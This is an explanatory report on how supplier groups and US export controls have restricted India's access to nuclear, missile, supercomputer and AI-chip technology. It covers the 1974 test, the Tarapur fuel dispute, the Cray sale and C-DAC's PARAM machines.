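# India's experience of technology denial and its response to AI export controls

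## What is a technology denial regime, and which ones has India faced?

"Technology denial regime" is the common Indian term for a set of national laws and supplier agreements that withhold sensitive technology from particular countries. India was a main target for about three decades after its first nuclear test in 1974. Suppliers refused it reactor fuel, a supercomputer and rocket engines because they feared military use. India has since joined three of the four main supplier groups and applied to the fourth, according to Bhandari's *Export Controls*, a memo for the Council on Foreign Relations. But it again depends on technology that another state can withhold, because the most capable AI chips and many of the strongest AI models come from American companies.

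The limits of supplier-group membership explain part of the puzzle. Partners in the MTCR, the missile-related group that India joined in 2016, have affirmed that membership does not entitle a partner to another's technology or oblige any partner to supply it. The rules on AI chips rest on US law alone, so India's membership of three supplier groups gives it no vote on them.

### The term and the complaint behind it

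"Technology denial regime" is an Indian term, and the governments that run these controls speak instead of export control or non-proliferation. In *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*, the former Indian diplomat Sood (2018) recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s India saw the supplier groups as a way to keep civilian technology from developing countries "under the guise of curbing horizontal proliferation", the spread of weapons to new countries. Indians complained that the suppliers policed the newcomers while the superpowers kept adding to their own arsenals, which is known as vertical proliferation. Some called this neo-colonialism. By Sood's account, though, India saw only the nuclear and missile groups as aimed at itself.

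The phrase has since gained a wider meaning. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami's February 2026 study from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, applies it to nuclear, space, defence and supercomputing controls, and to American restrictions on China's access to semiconductors and AI.

Suppliers reject the charge of discrimination. The Nuclear Suppliers Group maintains that "cooperation is the principle and restrictions are the exception", and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. That may well be accurate, but it does not answer India's complaint. India was one of those countries, and it disputed that it should have to open its whole nuclear programme to inspectors before it could buy anything.

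Much of the quarrel comes from dual-use technology, meaning goods or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A precision machine tool can shape parts for a car factory or for a uranium centrifuge. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but still ran a secret weapons programme. It sought industrial goods that no control list covered and used them to build equipment that the lists did cover. The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded in 1992 with a separate dual-use list. An exporting government can tell little from an item about how it will be used, so it has to judge the buyer. A buyer with a weapons programme will usually be at a disadvantage, even when its order is for peaceful use.

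### Treaties, supplier groups and national laws

In India, the term "technology denial regime" covers treaties, informal supplier groups and national export licensing laws. A treaty creates legal obligations, but only for the states that ratify it. An informal supplier group is an understanding among governments whose companies sell the technology. They agree on a list of sensitive items and on conditions of sale, but no court or inspectorate enforces the agreement. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each government approves or refuses exports itself, under its own licensing law.

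Governments therefore stop shipments under their own export laws. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most controls on dual-use goods, and its *Entity List FAQs* (2016) warn exporters of criminal and civil penalties for violations. American law can also reach organisations in countries outside the supplier groups. Sood cites 1993, when the United States sanctioned Indian and Russian organisations over the sale of rocket engines on the missile group's list, although neither country belonged to that group.

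A country that wants relief from a supplier group's rule needs every participant to agree to change it, but a single government can lift a national restriction and later reimpose it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and India's objection

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that a successor in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, was the main attempt to prevent that. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, sets out a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and to the "fullest possible exchange"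 of equipment and knowledge for it (Article IV). States with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on or help others make them (Article I). All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China had tested in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and it qualified even though it didn't join the treaty until 1992. India first tested in 1974, so under the treaty's definition it is still a non-nuclear-weapon state, even though it has nuclear weapons.

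India objects that this makes a permanent legal distinction between states that tested early and everyone else. India is right about the text, because no state can now meet a condition that expired in 1967, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto any amendment. The parties were to decide the treaty's future after 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Its disarmament promise has no deadline and no measure of progress. India had instead sought "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, through a 1965 UN resolution of which it was the lead co-sponsor.

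India had a security reason as well as a principled one for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT*, an industry account sympathetic to India, once the treaty's cutoff date was fixed, India could either stay out or sign as a non-weapon state and give up any nuclear deterrent against China and Pakistan. India's sense of fairness and its security interest both favored staying out, so it is hard to say how much each influenced the decision.

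Defenders of the treaty generally concede that it is unequal. They answer that five states already had the bomb, that none would have given it up in order to sign, and that the realistic alternative was more nuclear states rather than none. A movable cutoff date would have rewarded each new test with legal recognition. Non-nuclear states also value their neighbours' promise to stay non-nuclear, which they gain from the treaty. About 190 states have joined. South Africa dismantled a secret arsenal before joining, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Nine countries, four of them outside the treaty, have nuclear weapons today, a total far below Kennedy's range. The treaty isn't the only reason the total is so low (alliances and cost surely mattered), but the total is evidence in its favour.

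Even if the date was unfair, that did not give India a right to nuclear trade, because Article IV gives its rights to "all the Parties" and India chose not to be one. India could fairly say that the treaty affected it without its consent. Article III forbids parties to send nuclear material or specialised equipment to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", including those that never signed, without safeguards, which are inspections to check that nothing goes to weapons. India was willing to accept safeguards on what it imported, but the suppliers added the harder condition that everything else be inspected too.

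### What each regime controls

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) grew out of meetings that followed India's 1974 nuclear test. India is not among its 48 participating governments, which decide by consensus. The group's "trigger list" covers items made specially for nuclear use, whose export triggers a requirement for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A second list covers dual-use goods. Since 1992 the group has also required full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all of a country's nuclear facilities, for nuclear supply to non-nuclear-weapon states. The World Nuclear Association stresses that this was the suppliers' policy and went further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. In September 2008 the group lifted that condition for India in an exception usually called the 2008 waiver. The text of the decision, *India NSG Exemption* (2008),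 permits trigger-list exports to India for use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards.

Seven industrial democracies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members, who also decide by consensus. It concentrates on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Its most restricted category includes space launch vehicles and their engines, because a rocket that lifts a satellite can also carry a warhead. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports in this category, "regardless of the purpose of the export". That wording matters for India's space programme, which wanted cryogenic engines to lift heavy satellites. These engines burn very cold liquefied gases, usually hydrogen and oxygen.

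The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states including India, began work in 1996 as the successor to the Western embargo system of the Cold War. It covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, with categories for electronics and computers. Members agree on the lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to allow a given sale. Goswami argues that the consensus rule has slowed the addition of new technologies because any member, including Russia, can block an update.

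The Australia Group was formed in 1985, after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war. Its participants require export licences for 89 chemicals that can be used to make such weapons, and for certain pathogens and production equipment. They have no binding obligations, apply the controls nationally, and say they refuse a sale only when they have a well-founded concern that the goods would be used for weapons. India became the 43rd member by consensus in January 2018, according to the Australia Group (2018).

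The US Entity List differs in that one government writes it and it names specific buyers. BIS first published it in February 1997 to flag organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and later added activities contrary to American security or foreign policy as grounds for listing. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed organisation, most commonly with a presumption of denial. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee of US departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. In January 2025 BIS removed three Indian nuclear bodies, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the country's leading nuclear laboratory.

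Bhandari contrasts the four supplier groups with newer American measures. The groups control goods without singling out any country, and India values them for that reason. The newer measures try to keep technology within a chosen set of countries, and the United States increasingly adopts them outside the groups.

### Chips, compute and frontier models

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a large model means running thousands of these chips together, often for months, to adjust billions of internal numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable available at the time.

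A government can restrict access to AI technology because advanced chips are physical objects that a few companies design and a small number of plants make. American law covers the American designers and many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. The stated justification is that the technology is dual-use, since chips and models that serve a hospital or a bank could also serve a foreign military.

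The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took this furthest, sorting countries into three tiers of access to AI chips. *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the unpublished weights of certain models. The Commerce Department justified the rule on national security and foreign policy grounds in its text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, but kept the legal power to write another.

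Technology denial affects chip owners and AI model users differently. A company that owns its chips can keep using them after the seller's government turns hostile, though it may struggle to replace them. Most users of a closed frontier model don't have its weights and can only use it over the internet. They depend on continued supply, as a reactor depends on fuel, and lose access when the provider cuts it off.

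India uses two terms to describe its wish to avoid such exposure. Strategic autonomy is its stated aim of staying free to decide without depending on any one power. Sovereign AI means models and computing that a country controls and no foreign government can switch off.

### The main episodes

| Date | Episode | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | India tests a nuclear device, and Western suppliers begin to withhold nuclear technology | National decisions |
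| 1978 | The NSG's first export guidelines appear | Supplier group |
| Late 1980s | The United States refuses India the supercomputer it first sought; seven governments found the MTCR | National law; supplier group |
| 1992–93 | The NSG requires full-scope safeguards; the United States imposes sanctions over Russian cryogenic engines for India | Supplier group; national law |
| 1998 | India tests nuclear weapons, and the United States imposes sanctions | National law |
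| 2008 | The NSG permits nuclear trade with India without full-scope safeguards | Supplier group |
| 2016–18 | India joins the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, but not the NSG | Supplier groups |
| 2025 | The United States issues the AI Diffusion Rule in January and abandons it in May | National law |
| 2026 | The United States uses export controls in June to cut off two advanced AI models | National law |

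## What did India lose after its 1974 nuclear test?

India lost Canadian help with its reactors almost at once, American fuel within a decade, and access to most of the remaining world market for reactors in 1992. The process took that long because the suppliers disagreed about how hard to press India. In Washington, the President, Congress and the nuclear licensing agency fought over each shipment for years.

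### How India made the device

On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists set off a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. They put its yield at 12 kilotons, a little less than the Hiroshima bomb's. Most accounts trace its plutonium to CIRUS, a research reactor near Mumbai that Canada had supplied in the 1950s under an aid programme for Commonwealth countries. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sarkar, 2012) reports that the United States provided heavy water for the reactor under a contract of March 1960.

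Heavy water slows the neutrons in a reactor so that it can run on natural uranium, some of which turns into plutonium. By 1964, India had its own working plant for reprocessing, which means chemically separating the plutonium from the used fuel. Its scientists then built an implosion device, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a runaway chain reaction starts. India carried out these later steps itself, using plutonium from a foreign reactor that ran with at least some foreign heavy water.

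International inspectors did not monitor CIRUS. Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed, as Stewart (2025) notes in *Finally a functional regime*, a history of the NSG based on British archives. Canada and the United States relied on India's assurances that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes.

### Was a "peaceful nuclear explosion" allowed?

Both suppliers thought India had broken its word. The United States had warned India in November 1970 that it would not consider using CIRUS plutonium in an explosive to be peaceful research, whatever the explosive's purpose. After the test, a senior State Department official called the use of American heavy water "a contravention of the terms". The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Secretary of State Henry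 Kissinger privately admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy".

The United States was slower to admit its part in public. India's ambassador had insisted that everything in the device was Indian. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, later told the U.S. Senate (1980) that this was a lie and that the State Department had at first tried to support it. By the summer of 1976, the Ford administration could no longer deny that American material might have gone into the test, as Sarkar (2019) recounts in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*.

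India's foreign secretary told the US embassy that the explosion was for purposes such as mining and earth moving. This was a recognised idea in 1974, though it sounds like a pretext now. Both superpowers had set off what they called peaceful nuclear explosions, and the NPT provided for sharing the benefits. India had not joined the NPT but had signed the 1963 test ban, which permitted underground tests. Sarkar concludes that the test broke no treaty India had joined, and that the American position was in effect that peaceful explosives stopped being peaceful when India made them. Kissinger came close to conceding this in August 1974, when he told Indian diplomats that such an explosion "had a different meaning and significance for a developing country".

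The treaty argument helps India less than it seems to. The NPT offered the benefits of peaceful explosions to its own members, and it barred the non-nuclear ones from building any nuclear explosive themselves. The absence of a treaty also doesn't settle what India had promised its two suppliers, which depended on the meaning of "peaceful". India could argue that the United States spelled out its reading only in 1970, ten years after the heavy water contract, and the United States could reply that India went ahead despite more than three years' notice.

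The suppliers had the better case on the technology. India argued at the IAEA in 1977 that its kind of device was built narrow to fit down a shaft and would need extensive changes to become a deliverable weapon. That may be true, but the hard part was getting plutonium to explode at all, and India had done that. In a 1976 treaty on their own peaceful explosions, the superpowers also recognised no essential difference between the technology of a peaceful device and that of a weapon.

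### Canada withdraws and the suppliers meet in secret

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and formally ended it in 1976. Its engineers had been helping India build two power reactors in Rajasthan. The first took about eight years from the start of construction to commercial operation. The second, which India had to finish largely alone, took thirteen.

Kissinger decided in early August 1974 to bring the main nuclear exporters together. He didn't want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote", according to National Security Archive documents, and he chose a small, discreet meeting over a public conference. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London, and the "London Club" became the NSG.

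Dean Rust, then an official at the US arms control agency, explained the group's purpose in an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Common rules were meant to stop buyers from playing one supplier off against another. The group met in secret for its first 18 months because its members expected developing countries to call it a cartel. French officials had also called it a cartel when they hesitated to join.

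The 1975 guidelines required buyers to promise not to use imports in nuclear explosions and to accept inspection of what they bought. Suppliers agreed to show restraint in selling reprocessing and uranium enrichment plants. But the members could not agree on full-scope safeguards, the inspection of all of a country's nuclear activities. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted them. France had not signed the NPT and would not impose its terms on others, and Kissinger had promised the French that the group would act only by consensus. Stewart finds that this disagreement left the group unfinished. After meeting in September 1977, it did not meet again until March 1991.

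So for about its first 17 years, the group founded because of India's test did not shut India out of the market. India could still import from any supplier that accepted inspections at the imported plant alone. The Soviet Union agreed on that basis in 1988 to build two large reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India.

### The American law of 1978

The US Congress went further than the suppliers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 10 March 1978, required full-scope safeguards for American nuclear exports to states without recognised nuclear-weapon status. It gave buyers a grace period of 18 to 24 months. Senator John Glenn, its main sponsor in the Senate, called India's test a "prime motivation" for the act, and a House committee expected that India and South Africa would be most affected.

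The Carter administration supported full-scope safeguards but had opposed an automatic cut-off because its officials feared that buyers would look for other suppliers or become self-sufficient. Congress softened the bill in response. Under the final version, the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to refuse a licence if the conditions were not met, but the President could authorise the export anyway. Congress then had 60 days to block it by a vote of both chambers.

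### The fight over fuel for Tarapur

All of this affected the Tarapur power station, north of Mumbai. General Electric had built two 210-megawatt reactors there, which began commercial operation in October 1969, according to Business India (1993). They needed enriched uranium, which India did not produce. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all of it for 30 years, and India promised to use no other fuel at Tarapur, to accept inspections, and not to reprocess the used fuel without American consent.

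After the 1974 test, Kissinger stopped fuel shipments until India confirmed that it would use the fuel only at Tarapur. The NRC had just taken over export licensing, and its procedure allowed the public to object. Environmental groups, including the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected in 1976 and again in 1978.

In January 1978 Carter told the Indian parliament that the fuel would come. The two governments' joint statement, quoted by Basu, promised only every effort "consistent with American law". Two months later Carter signed the new law. By then a 7.6-tonne fuel shipment was six months late. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told parliament that the delays had already cut Tarapur's output and disrupted the fuel factory at Hyderabad (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium*, 1978).

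Opposition members asked why India didn't buy elsewhere. Desai replied that the agreement forbade it until the Americans actually refused. "There is no breach of agreement yet", he said. A delay was therefore worse in one way than a refusal, which would have freed India to find another seller. Desai also said that signing the NPT would have brought "a copious supply immediately", but that he would close Tarapur before he signed it.

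That spring the NRC declined to license the 7.6 tonnes. Carter authorised the shipment himself, and the House voted 227 to 181 against blocking it, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978). A further shipment of 16.8 tonnes went ahead in March 1979, although two NRC commissioners thought it failed the legal test.

The largest dispute came in 1980, over two applications for nearly 40 tonnes of fuel. India had filed both before the law's deadline for applications and had expected deliveries to start before the deadline for exports, in March 1980, but the American government's delays pushed them past that date. The State Department argued that India should not lose its fuel because of those delays. The NRC's lawyers replied that Congress had wanted a firm cut-off, and in May the commissioners unanimously declined to issue the licences. Carter overruled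 them on 19 June.

The U.S. Senate heard arguments from both sides that week. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, argued that cutting off fuel would do more damage than sending the shipment. India had said that it would consider itself free of its own promises if the fuel were cut off. It held some 200 tonnes of used American fuel, containing more than a tonne of plutonium, and could reprocess it or send the inspectors home. The Soviet Union, which had just invaded Afghanistan, had offered to supply Tarapur instead.

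Glenn and other senators answered that if India got an exemption, every other country would ask for one. Rowen called the used fuel "a kind of hostage" and India's position blackmail. He pointed out that the agreement would expire in 1993 anyway, after which India could do as it liked with the plutonium. One NRC commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, doubted that India needed fuel urgently, because he understood that it had enough to last until 1983. But the State Department said that fresh fuel had almost run out by August 1979 and that the reactors had been running below capacity to save it.

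On 18 September 1980 the House voted 298 to 98 against the shipment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Senate allowed it by two votes, and the export could proceed because blocking it required both chambers. But only one of the two consignments had arrived by May 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India, US likely to part ways on nuclear accord*. By then, American officials had told an Indian delegation that they could offer no hope of more, and had suggested ending the agreement amicably.

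France took over as Tarapur's fuel supplier, with American consent, and its first fuel reached India in May 1983. China and then Russia later supplied the plant. India kept it under inspection throughout.

### Why Indians remember a broken contract

In April 1981, foreign minister P. V. Narasimha Rao told parliament that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty and that a later American law could not apply to it retroactively (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). He said some delays had been so long that they "almost amount to default". A 1978 Indian newspaper editorial, *US blackmail* (Girilal Jain Archive), was blunter. It accused the NRC of repudiating a contract and noted that the commission had just approved uranium for western Europe.

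India was largely right about the contract. The United States had promised fuel until 1993 but stopped about ten years early, because a new American law imposed a condition that was not in the agreement. International law does not generally accept a new domestic law as an excuse for breaking an agreement. Christopher himself warned the Senate that defaulting would call America's reputation as a supplier into question. The best American reply is that India had broken faith first, by using American heavy water to make an explosive. But the heavy water was supplied under a different contract, and India had accepted inspections at Tarapur, although one senator complained that it had not fully cooperated with them.

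Two American administrations worked hard to keep the fuel shipments going, and Washington agreed to let France take over as supplier. India also had leverage, since the plutonium in the used fuel gave the Americans a strong reason not to abandon the arrangement. The popular version leaves all of this out. Still, none of it would have reassured an Indian planner, because even after a president had given his word in the Indian parliament, it took an executive order and a vote in Congress to deliver 7.6 tonnes of uranium.

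### The 1992 rule

The NSG became active again after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. France was by then joining the NPT, which removed the old obstacle to requiring full-scope safeguards. In April 1992 the members made these safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Stewart notes that most members already had a similar policy but applied it inconsistently. Because all the members now belonged to the treaty, the rule did not reduce their trade with one another.

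The rule hurt India more than anything the group had done in the 1970s. No supplier could now offer softer terms than the rest, and India could not accept the condition without opening its weapons-related plants to inspectors. The rule allowed exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. Russia continued with Kudankulam and also supplied enriched uranium, and other members complained. The general ban stayed in place until the 2008 waiver.

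### The cost to India's nuclear power programme

Business India reported that an American embargo on spare parts forced the operators at Tarapur to downgrade each reactor from 210 to 160 megawatts, a loss of almost a quarter.

The loss across the whole programme is harder to measure. In 1984 India's atomic energy department planned for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country reached only about 2,700. Most of its reactors ran on domestic natural uranium, and in the 2000s the mines could not keep up. The average load factor, meaning actual output as a share of what the reactors could produce at full power, fell from about 90 per cent in 2002–03 to about 50 per cent in 2008–09. Imported uranium would have prevented much of that fall. But foreign suppliers were only partly to blame for the missed target, because India had also been slow to open new mines and was short of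 money for reactors.

India responded by building the whole nuclear supply chain at home, including uranium mining, fuel fabrication, heavy water production, reactor design, reprocessing and waste management, according to the World Nuclear Association. Indian scientists also tested a fuel for Tarapur that mixed uranium with recovered plutonium, in case foreign supplies stopped. A large fast breeder reactor, a type that can produce more fissile material than it consumes, started its first chain reaction in April 2026. The programme is still small for a country of India's size. It had 24 operable reactors in October 2026, with a capacity of about 7.9 gigawatts, and nuclear power supplied 3 per cent of India's electricity in 2024.

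### Did India build a bomb straight away?

Soon after the test, a British assessment that circulated in NATO estimated that India could make a weapon within six to twelve months. As far as historians can tell, India didn't build one in that time. Sarkar cites two histories of the programme that date the decision to build an arsenal to 1988–89 and describe it as a response to Pakistan's weapons programme. Desai, who became prime minister in 1977, opposed the bomb and further tests, and moved a leader of the 1974 team out of the country's main nuclear laboratory. Indira Gandhi, who had authorised the 1974 test, returned to power in 1980. When scientists pressed her to go further, she told them she was "basically against weapons of mass destruction".

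Other evidence points to a less settled policy. In 1981 a US senator cited intelligence reports of new construction at the Pokhran test site, apparently in preparation for another explosion. Desai had ruled out even a "peaceful" explosion, but Gandhi would not do so after she returned to office. Under both leaders, India refused to open all its plants to inspectors. India seems to have been keeping its options open, committing to neither the crash programme that NATO feared nor a renunciation.

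Critics of the controls take the long pause as proof that the suppliers misjudged India. Sarkar argues that it refutes "nuclear fatalism", her term for the belief that any state able to build the bomb will do so. The controls also missed purchases by Pakistan, which was buying industrial parts for a secret enrichment plant while Congress argued over fuel for an inspected Indian power station. Britain had signs of this as early as 1976, but the NSG had no list covering such goods and soon stopped meeting.

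Supporters of the controls reply that suppliers have to judge what a buyer can do, because they cannot know what its next government will want, and India did eventually build a nuclear arsenal. They could add that the controls may have helped to delay it, though Sarkar gives more weight to India's own economic priorities. In January 1972, more than two years before Pokhran, Pakistan's leader told his scientists to pursue a bomb, which weakens the claim that India's test set off Pakistan's programme.

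## How did India respond when it was refused a supercomputer?

India bought a weaker American supercomputer, set up a laboratory to build its own, and later went back to buying American ones. The American refusal was only partial, and the Indian machine was slower in use than its specifications suggested. The popular Indian account, in which Washington refused India a Cray and Indian engineers built something far better for less money, is therefore only partly true.

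### The machine India wanted and the one it got

India wanted the computer mainly to forecast the monsoon, on which most of the region's farming depends. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, so over half of the forecast period had passed before the forecast was ready.

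Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Ronald Reagan had signed a memorandum on advanced technology in 1985, and Indian officials treated the supercomputer as a test of the agreement. They preferred the XMP-24, a two-processor model from the American company Cray Research. N. Seshagiri, who headed the government's computer development, said India would not pull an old machine out of America's "garbage pit". But in March 1987 the United States offered a less powerful model than the XMP-24, and Reuters reported that officials in New Delhi were disappointed.

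India accepted the offer anyway. That October the two governments signed one agreement on the sale and another on future computer exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India would buy the single-processor XMP-14 for about $20 million. Cray had previously sold that model only to buyers in allied Western countries and to the Arabian-American Oil Company, so India was getting a machine that no other developing country had.

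Gandhi accepted the offer in a letter to Reagan, now in the National Security Archive (1987). He wrote that the supercomputer had acquired "a special symbolic status" and hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements". A month later his government was more positive in public. Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a written answer to the upper house of parliament, confirms that Washington did not consider the XMP-24 "releasable". But the minister, K. Natwar Singh, insisted that the XMP-14 met India's needs and used the same kind of processor as the XMP-24.

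India signed the contract with Cray on 5 May 1988, another minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988). The machine went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi, where it was inaugurated on 25 March 1989, according to the centre's own history (NCMRWF).

### Why Washington hesitated

American officials feared that the technology would leak to the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. They already had this fear about supercomputers elsewhere. CIA's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), the minutes of a meeting that year, records an international arrangement that kept Soviet-bloc nationals away from such machines. Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds.

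They also feared that India would use the computer to design weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* explains that a supercomputer can simulate the shock wave that sets off a nuclear warhead, or the forces on a missile from launch to impact. A designer can then try many versions without building and testing each one. The concern was reasonable, since India had detonated an implosion device in 1974 and was developing missiles. Washington had the same concern about Israel, a friendlier country, and in 1989 Cray failed to get a licence to sell a supercomputer to the Technion, an Israeli university.

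India replied that it needed the supercomputer for weather forecasting and would protect the technology. Some Indians also doubted that withholding it would achieve much. *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them* (Siddhartha, 1996), a presentation to Indian industry, cited a 1990 report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, which concluded that nuclear weapons could be designed without supercomputers. India's own test supports that conclusion. But even if a country can build its first bomb without a supercomputer, having one can help it make smaller warheads with fewer tests.

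### Americans in the computer room

The hardest part of the negotiation was end-use monitoring, in which the seller's government checks how a buyer uses a product after delivery. The United States at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. By December 1986 observers generally believed that the United States had dropped both demands, though the draft agreement was secret.

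Some form of American presence remained. Siddhartha listed "non-nuclear" use and on-site surveillance by US government officials as conditions. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reported that the weather centre's machine was under direct American security until 1994.

In May 1992 the Times of India complained of "American highhandedness" after the restrictions kept Indian engineers from using the weather computer for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the episode as proof that the safeguards worked. It also suggests that Washington's concern about diversion was justified, since the computer had been sold for weather forecasting.

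### C-DAC and the case for many small processors

India began looking for an alternative before the Cray negotiations ended. The National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore showed in 1986 that a small parallel computer, the Flosolver, could work. Gandhi asked the electronics department for a parallel-processing project in 1986–87, according to Business Standard. The government launched the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988, three months after signing the contract for the XMP-14.

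That order of events does not fit the claim that India started building supercomputers because it could not buy one. *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, a mid-1990s survey by Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science, attributes the effort to "delays" in getting the Cray and to confidence that India could develop the technology itself. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), a lecture by a senior director of C-DAC, gives a simpler account, stating that the sale "is denied" and not mentioning the Cray that arrived.

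C-DAC had three years to deliver a machine with a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion arithmetic operations a second. Patnaik puts its budget at 375 million rupees and Kuvelkar at 300 million. Both figures are higher than the cost of the weather Cray, which the head of the Flosolver team put at 200 million rupees, according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994), though C-DAC's budget paid for a new institution as well as a computer. In a popular retelling by The Better India, C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, had promised Gandhi that the whole effort would cost less than a Cray. Patnaik converts the budget to only $12 million, but he uses a mid-1990s exchange rate, and the rupee had lost more than half its dollar value since 1988.

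A Cray got its speed from one or a few very fast processors, which were difficult to make and easy for Washington to control. C-DAC chose parallel processing, which joins many ordinary processors and gives each a share of the work. To forecast the weather, for example, programmers divide the map into blocks and assign each block to a processor. Each processor calculates the next few minutes of weather in its block, then exchanges results with the processors handling adjacent blocks, because wind and moisture move between them. The processors repeat this until the forecast is complete.

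The drawback is that some work can't be divided. If 5 per cent of a program must run on a single processor, then 256 processors make the whole program only about 19 times faster:

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/256) ≈ 18.6

Processors also lose time waiting for each other's results. So programmers have to rewrite their software to suit a parallel machine, and its advertised speed is a poor guide to how it will perform on a particular task.

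C-DAC built a working 64-processor prototype in about two years and took it to a conference in Zurich in 1990. It delivered the full PARAM 8000, with 256 processors, in the summer of 1991, on time and within budget. "Param" means "supreme" in Sanskrit and is also short for "parallel machine". The work took more than 300 person-years, and C-DAC's software for its first machines had over a million lines of code.

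"Only the chips were imported", Patnaik writes, but those chips did all the calculating. They were transputers, made by the British company Inmos, with built-in links for connecting one chip to another. C-DAC found them too weak by 1992 and moved to Intel's i860 for the PARAM 8600, then to SuperSPARC processors for the PARAM 9000. The supercomputers India built after the American refusal therefore came to depend on American chips, which the US government allowed it to buy.

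Goswami classes the supercomputer controls as a "Fragile Bloc", in which suppliers hold the key technology but cooperate too little to stop a buyer from going elsewhere. This is only partly convincing, because the United States and Japan, the main makers of complete supercomputers, had agreed on ground rules for competing over the Indian sale. The larger gap in the controls was that India could still buy the processors. Current American controls on AI chips apply to the processors themselves.

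### Was PARAM 28 times faster than the Cray?

Indian accounts often claim that the PARAM 8000 was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that Washington refused. The number seems to come from a Washington Post report of March 1993, reprinted in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*. But that report compared two other machines, the latest PARAM at the time and a second Cray that India had ordered for the Indian Institute of Science.

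By a rough estimate, the PARAM 8000 was two and a half times as fast on paper as the XMP-24 that India was refused. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993), a newsletter item posted online, gives the later PARAM 8600 a peak speed of 6 gigaflops. If that was 28 times the second Cray's speed, the Cray ran at about 0.2 gigaflops, which is plausible for a single XMP processor. The XMP-24 had two processors, so its peak would have been around 0.4 gigaflops, compared with about 1 gigaflop for the PARAM 8000.

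The PARAM 8000 sustained only 0.1 to 0.2 gigaflops, or 10 to 20 per cent of its peak, according to Patnaik. The Cray would also have run below its peak, so the two were probably in the same class on problems that suited a parallel machine. That was impressive for a team that had started almost from scratch in 1988, even without the claim that the PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray.

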